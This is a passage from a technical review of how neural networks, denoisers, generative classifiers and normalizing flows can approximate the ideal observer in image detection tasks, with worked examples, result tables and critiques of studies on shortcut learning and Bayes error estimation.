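A network can learn to approximate the ideal observer from examples alone. Suppose that images of a certain kind contain a target with probability q, and the network outputs p. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is on average

−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

which is smallest when p = q. A flexible enough network with unlimited training data would therefore output the exact posterior probability for every image. Nobody would have to model the backgrounds, provided that there were enough labelled examples.

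Zhou and colleagues tested this on four detection tasks. They started with a network that had one convolutional layer and added layers until another one lowered the loss on held-out images by less than 1%. For the tasks with random backgrounds, they generated between 100,000 and 400,000 backgrounds and added fresh noise each time they used one in training, to stop the network from memorising the noise.

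They scored the networks by AUC, the probability that a random image with the target gets a higher output than a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. They also calculated the AUC of the Hotelling observer, which is the best observer that only adds up weighted pixel values. Its weights are

w = K⁻¹ × (mean image with target − mean image without target)

where K is the average covariance matrix of the pixels.

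| Task | Network's AUC | Hotelling observer's AUC | Network's efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed target, fixed background | 0.890 | 0.831 | 99% |
| Fixed target, lumpy backgrounds | 0.907 | 0.808 | 95% |
| Variable target, lumpy backgrounds | 0.853 | 0.508 | 95% |
| Fixed target, mammogram-like backgrounds | 0.887 | 0.845 | Unknown |

The first efficiency is relative to an exact formula, and the next two to MCMC. The results are impressive, but 400 test images are too few to measure efficiency precisely.

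Nobody had applied MCMC to the mammogram-like backgrounds, so the only check was that the network should beat the Hotelling observer. A network that fails this check is not ideal, but passing is only weak evidence that it is. When the target's position varied, for instance, the Hotelling observer was barely better than chance, so even a network with an AUC of 0.6 would have passed.

The Hotelling observer is hard to compute for large images. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, so its covariance matrix has more than 22 billion entries. One approach is to reduce each image to a few weighted sums, called channels, and calculate the ideal observer from those. *Constructing efficient channels for ideal observers using the conjugate gradient method* (Zhou, 2026) builds the channels one at a time from the errors that remain at each step of solving for the Hotelling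 weights. This avoids inverting a matrix, and in lumpy backgrounds the channels preserved enough information to estimate ideal performance accurately. Like the filter-based observers for speed and disparity, an observer that uses channels is ideal only for the information its channels keep.

Sometimes a trained observer is "ideal" only in the sense that it is the best observer of a particular design. DiMattina and Baker (2019), in *Modeling second-order boundary perception*, asked people which way the boundary between two textures leaned. They fitted a simple network to people's answers, then fitted the same network to the correct answers and called the result the ideal observer. When the boundary leaned by 45 degrees, both versions used the whole of each texture. When it was only a few degrees from vertical, both relied on the area near the boundary. Comparing the weights shows where in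 the image each version gets its information, which accuracy can't show. But a different network might do better than the one fitted to the correct answers.

### Denoisers and generative classifiers

A network trained on labelled images has to learn a new task whenever the target changes. Zhou (2026), in *Score-Based Ideal Observer Approximation via Denoising Score Matching for Signal-Known-Exactly Detection Tasks*, avoids this by training a denoising network only on images without a target. If a target s adds to the image, then the probability of an image g with the target is the probability of g − s without it:

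log-likelihood ratio = ln p(g − s) − ln p(g)

To find this difference, we only need to know how fast ln p changes as the image changes from g to g − s. This rate of change is called the score, and for Gaussian noise a denoiser provides it:

score = (denoised image − noisy image) / noise variance

Suppose an image is a single pixel, the background has mean 0 and variance 3, and the noise has variance 1. The best denoiser multiplies the pixel's value, g, by 3/4, so the score is −g/4. If g is 3 and the target would add 2, the average score between 1 and 3 is −0.5. Multiplying this by −2, the change from 3 to 1, gives a log-likelihood ratio of 1, so the image is e ≈ 2.7 times as likely with the target as without it.

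Once trained, the same denoiser works for any additive target, without a separate Markov chain for each image. A researcher could use it to calculate how detectable various faint watermarks are, then compare this with how easily a network learns them. However, Zhou's simulations use lumpy backgrounds, and most objects in photographs aren't additive.

Generative classifiers, a more general approach, learn p(image | label) for each label and then apply Bayes' rule. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. To classify an image, they add noise to it and have the model predict that noise given each possible label. They repeat this with several noise samples and choose the label with the lowest average error. This error is related to the likelihood but doesn't measure it exactly.

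These classifiers were compared with ordinary networks trained on the same images. Each dataset has a standard test and a harder one on which shortcuts should fail. In Waterbirds, for example, the score on the harder test is the accuracy for the combination of bird and background that the classifier gets wrong most often.

| Dataset | Ordinary test: standard network | Ordinary test: generative | Harder test: standard network | Harder test: generative |
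|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 79.4% |
| Celebrity faces (hair colour) | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 69.4% |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| Satellite images | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 35.8% |

Li and colleagues attribute the improvement to the training objective. An ordinary network can stop learning once a shortcut classifies most training pictures correctly, but a generative model must learn to reproduce both the bird and the background. The diffusion models also had more parameters (395 million, compared with 26 million for a ResNet-50), but larger ordinary networks did no better on Waterbirds.

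A perfect ordinary network and a perfect generative classifier would give identical answers, because both would have the exact posterior for the training distribution and would use a shortcut as much as the data justified. The generative classifier's advantage must therefore come from how imperfect models learn from limited data. On Waterbirds it did better than the ordinary network on both tests, which suggests that it was closer to the ideal observer. On a fifth dataset, of text comments, it scored lower than the ordinary network on the ordinary test (79.8% against 90.6%) but higher on the harder test (61.4% against 53.3%). It relied less on the shortcut there, but it was a worse approximation of the ideal observer for the ordinary data.

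Li and colleagues also study an artificial example in which the ideal observer is easy to calculate. The core feature averages +1 in one category and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.15. A shortcut feature indicates the correct category 90% of the time. A core value x contributes 2x/0.15² ≈ 89x to the log-likelihood ratio, and the shortcut contributes only ln 9 ≈ 2.2. The ideal observer therefore follows the shortcut only when x is within about 0.025 of zero, which almost never happens. With limited data and many irrelevant features, logistic regression, an ordinary classifier, relied heavily on the shortcut. Linear discriminant analysis, a simple generative classifier, gave it almost no weight after only 16 examples.

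When the core feature's standard deviation rose to 0.6, the generative classifier did worse than logistic regression on both kinds of test. The ideal observer for these noisier data should sometimes follow the shortcut. It would be right about 97.5% of the time overall but only 84% when the two features conflicted, compared with 95% for an observer that used only the core feature. A generative classifier isn't necessarily close to this ideal, and one that avoids shortcuts may be further from it.

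A normalising flow provides an exact likelihood under its own model. It is a network that converts an image x into a set of numbers z through reversible steps, and it learns to make z follow a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian. The likelihood is then

ln p(x) = ln p(z) + ln |det(∂z/∂x)|

where the last term corrects for how much the network stretches or compresses the space of images. Training one flow for each label gives a likelihood ratio without sampling.

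Small errors add up in both flows and diffusion models. Suppose the log-likelihood under "cow" is too high by one ten-thousandth for each of the 150,000 numbers in a photograph, perhaps because the model handles grass texture slightly better under that label. The total error is 15, which multiplies the odds of a cow by about 3 million. A diffusion classifier also has to run its network many times for every possible label, an amount of computation that Li and colleagues call "impractically high".

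### Estimating the Bayes error directly

Often a researcher wants only the accuracy of the ideal observer and not its answer to each image. If p is the posterior probability of the first of two categories, the Bayes error is the average over images of

min(p, 1 − p)

One way to estimate p is to have many people label each picture. If 100%, 90%, 60% and 0% of them see a cow in four pictures, the estimated Bayes error is (0 + 0.1 + 0.4 + 0)/4 = 12.5%. If a model's error rate is consistently below such an estimate, the model may be using something that the labellers didn't. For example, a watermark might reveal which team labelled a picture, and one team might call more of the doubtful shapes cows. Alternatively, the estimate could be wrong because the labellers were careless or shared a mistaken belief.

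Another approach uses the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new image the label of the most similar training image. For two categories and unlimited data, its error e limits the Bayes error to between

(1 − √(1 − 2e))/2 and e

A nearest-neighbour error of 20% would put the Bayes error between 11% and 20%. But photographs vary so much that even the nearest training image may be very different from the one being classified. The classifier's error can therefore be far above the value it would reach with unlimited data, which makes the lower limit too high. A model that did better than this limit might just have learned more from the same images.

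Estimating the Bayes error with and without a suspected cue measures how much the cue adds to the best possible accuracy. A single estimate is little help in detecting shortcuts, because a planted pixel that encodes the label would reduce the Bayes error almost to zero.

Flows can generate fairly realistic images with an exactly known Bayes error. Researchers can start with two Gaussian distributions, one per category, that have the same covariance and are separated by a d′ of 2. The ideal observer classifies samples from these distributions correctly 84% of the time. Running the samples backwards through one trained flow turns them into images. The flow is reversible, so no information is lost and the ideal observer for the images is also right 84% of the time. The images are only as realistic as the flow allows, but researchers can use them to check whether another method recovers the ideal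 observer's accuracy.

### Checking trained stand-ins

The texture experiments in *Limitations of CNNs for approximating the ideal observer*, where a reversible transformation pushed networks below the ideal, are a warning about trained stand-ins. Omer, Caucci and Kupinski (2020), in *CNN performance dependence on linear image processing*, describe an earlier version of this work at the University of Arizona. The two kinds of texture had the same average brightness everywhere and differed only in how their pixels varied together. For Gaussian textures with covariance matrices K₀ and K₁, the ideal observer has an exact formula:

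log-likelihood ratio = ½ gᵀ(K₀⁻¹ − K₁⁻¹)g + ½ ln(|K₀| / |K₁|)

Multiplying every image g by an invertible matrix A changes each covariance from K to AKAᵀ. A cancels in the formula, so the ideal observer's answers stay the same.

A network can fall far short of the ideal observer. With few training images, compressing the textures before giving them to a single-layer network raised its AUC from 0.56 to 0.93 (d′ from about 0.21 to 2.1). Compression can't improve an ideal observer, so the ideal d′ for the original images was at least 2.1, and the network's efficiency before compression was at most about 1%. If a researcher had used this network to set a structure-only bound, almost any competent model would have exceeded it and appeared to use a shortcut.

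This result also suggests an easy test for photographs, where the ideal is unknown. A researcher can apply several reversible transformations to the images and train the stand-in network from scratch on each version. If accuracy differs between versions by more than chance would explain, the network falls short of the ideal on at least one of them. Similar accuracy across versions would be weaker evidence that the network matches the ideal, because it might be equally inefficient on all of them.

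Nobody has derived an ideal observer for the scrambled letters that Zhu and Baldwin (2026) used in *Identification of letters distorted by physiologically-inspired spatial scrambling*. They used stand-ins instead, which they first checked on an easier task. People and networks had to identify the letters o, m, d and z. Some letters appeared in band-pass noise, which is limited to a range of spatial frequencies. Others consisted of many small striped patches, and the researchers either moved the patches at random or scrambled the smaller components that made up each patch.

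The researchers generated 100 random network designs and kept the best 20 for each type of distortion. They also adapted four existing networks, including ResNet-50. In band-pass noise, they compared the 20 networks with template matching, which they expected to be ideal. The difference was not significant (p = 0.19), and they concluded that the networks approximated ideal performance.

That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. The reported statistics (U = 19, p = 0.19) match a comparison of 20 networks with a single template-matching score. If so, the smallest possible p-value was about 0.095, and the result couldn't have been significant even if the template had outperformed every network. The statistics would also mean that at least one network outperformed the template, possibly because of measurement error or because the template isn't quite ideal. Template matching is ideal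 for white noise, but when noise has more power at some frequencies, the ideal observer should also give those frequencies less weight.

Zhu and Baldwin defined efficiency as the amount of distortion people could tolerate divided by the amount the networks could tolerate:

| Distortion | People's efficiency relative to the average model | Relative to the best model |
|---|---|---|
| Band-pass noise | 51% | 29% |
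| Moved patches | 13% | 10% |
| Scrambled components | 9% | 7% |

The right-hand column is the better estimate. Zhu and Baldwin argue that using many designs reduces the bias of any one of them, but no network can outperform the true ideal, so they all err by underestimating its performance. Averaging in weaker models therefore makes people look more efficient than they are. Even the figures in the right-hand column are upper limits, apart from measurement error, because the best model may also fall short of the ideal.

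(The figures for band-pass noise are ratios of contrast. Squaring them, to match the usual definition of efficiency, gives about 26% and 8%. This may explain much of the apparent difference from an earlier study of letters in broadband noise, which found 10%.)

The networks for scrambled letters are harder to trust. Each distortion had only 1,200 images for training, validation and testing combined, whereas ResNet-18 had 300,000 when it came close to ideal performance at detecting waves. The ranking of the distortions also depends on how one compares people with networks. When Zhu and Baldwin instead removed patches from the letters until the networks did only as well as people, the networks needed 18% of the patches for letters with scrambled components but only about 4% for the others. By this measure, people were most efficient with scrambled components, the distortion for which the table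 gives their lowest efficiency.

### When the stand-in learns the shortcut

Suppose a researcher trains a large network on the two-cue data from earlier and uses it as the ideal observer. A second network trained on the same data makes nearly the same errors, so it passes the test for shortcut learning, but the accuracy of both networks would fall from 87% to 25% if the shortcut reversed.

Even a perfect approximation of the ideal observer would have this limitation, because the true ideal observer uses the shortcut too. A generative model trained on photographs in which cows nearly always stand on grass will also have this problem, because it will assign a low probability to a cow on sand.

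A stand-in can also hide excessive reliance on a shortcut if it has the same weaknesses as the model under test. Hermann and colleagues found a shortcut bias of 0.53 in one network because they could calculate the optimal classifier. If they had used a second trained network of the same design instead, both networks would probably have relied too much on the amplified cue, and the measured bias would have been close to zero.

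To keep a stand-in from learning the shortcut, researchers can train it on data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. Suppose again that grass appears in 90% of cow pictures and 20% of others. A researcher can make grass appear in half of each group by giving cow pictures a weight of 0.56 with grass and 5 without, and other pictures a weight of 2.5 with grass and 0.625 without. An observer that is ideal for the reweighted data does not favour "cow" because of grass alone, but it can still use the background to locate the animal's outline.

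Reweighting puts most of the weight on a few pictures, so 1,000 cow pictures are only as informative as about 360 equally weighted ones. The researcher also has to know which pictures contain grass. Li and colleagues tested a method that balances the training data, but without labels for the shortcut it could balance only the categories. It raised the harder score for celebrity faces from 50.5% to 68.9%, almost matching the generative classifier. On Waterbirds it scored 31.6%, no better than ordinary training.

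Rendered scenes give researchers more control, because they can show every kind of animal on every kind of background equally often. But an observer trained on these scenes is at best ideal for rendered images. If it does badly on photographs, the fur or lighting may be unfamiliar, and the observer may also have learned regularities specific to the renderer.

Testing an approximate observer on a task with a known ideal observer can show whether it falls short, but good performance there may not carry over to other images. The network that detected waves almost perfectly did badly once the pixels were scrambled. The test task should therefore resemble the real one as closely as possible. Images from a normalizing flow with a known Bayes error may be closer to photographs than lumps or Gaussian textures are.

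Researchers can also train several very different kinds of model, such as convolutional networks, transformers and generative classifiers, on the same balanced data. Each model's accuracy is a lower bound on the ideal observer's, and the highest bound is the most useful. Researchers should choose the best model on one set of images and measure its accuracy on another, because the top score among many models is partly due to luck. Agreement between the models makes a shared weakness less likely, but it doesn't provide the upper bound needed to show that a model exceeds what structure allows.

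### Decoding a network's internal activity

An ideal observer for a task's images measures how well a network could have performed. If a network falls short, researchers train a decoder to test whether the network discarded the necessary information or kept it and used it badly, which the ideal observer alone doesn't show. The decoder is a classifier that receives the activity of one of the network's layers instead of the image.

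The best possible decoder is itself an ideal observer, with the layer's activity as its input. A standard network calculates this activity from the image and its answer from the activity, so on any given task

accuracy of ideal observer ≥ accuracy of best decoder ≥ accuracy of network

Suppose that on balanced pictures of cows and horses these accuracies are 95%, 90% and 60%. Then the layer has kept most of the information needed to tell the animals apart, but the later layers use it badly, perhaps because they give too much weight to the background. If the accuracies are instead 95%, 62% and 60%, most of that information is lost before this layer, and better weights in the later layers can't recover it. Tsoy and Konstantinov's network was closer to the first case, since retraining only its last layer removed most of its extra errors.

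*Assessing the Impact of Deep Neural Network-based Image Denoising* (2021) similarly analyzed networks that remove noise from images. It applied a version of the Hotelling observer to the output of successive layers and measured how well the observer could still detect a target. For networks with nonlinear layers, the study divided an observer's AUC after denoising by its AUC before. This ratio cannot exceed 1 for a true ideal observer, but it can for a trained one, because denoising may make the remaining information easier to learn from, just as compression did for the Arizona textures.

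Most decoders are linear, so they give only a lower bound on the information in a layer. A more powerful decoder can find more, but it may do so through calculations that the network never performs. Either kind can learn a shortcut if its training pictures contain one. For example, a decoder trained on pictures of cows that nearly always stand on grass may make it seem that a layer identifies cows when the layer represents only the grass.

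Decoding information from a network, such as traces of JPEG compression from a visual encoder, also doesn't show that the network uses it. A decoder can find a suspected shortcut and the layers where it appears, but researchers have to change the cue to find out whether the network relies on it.
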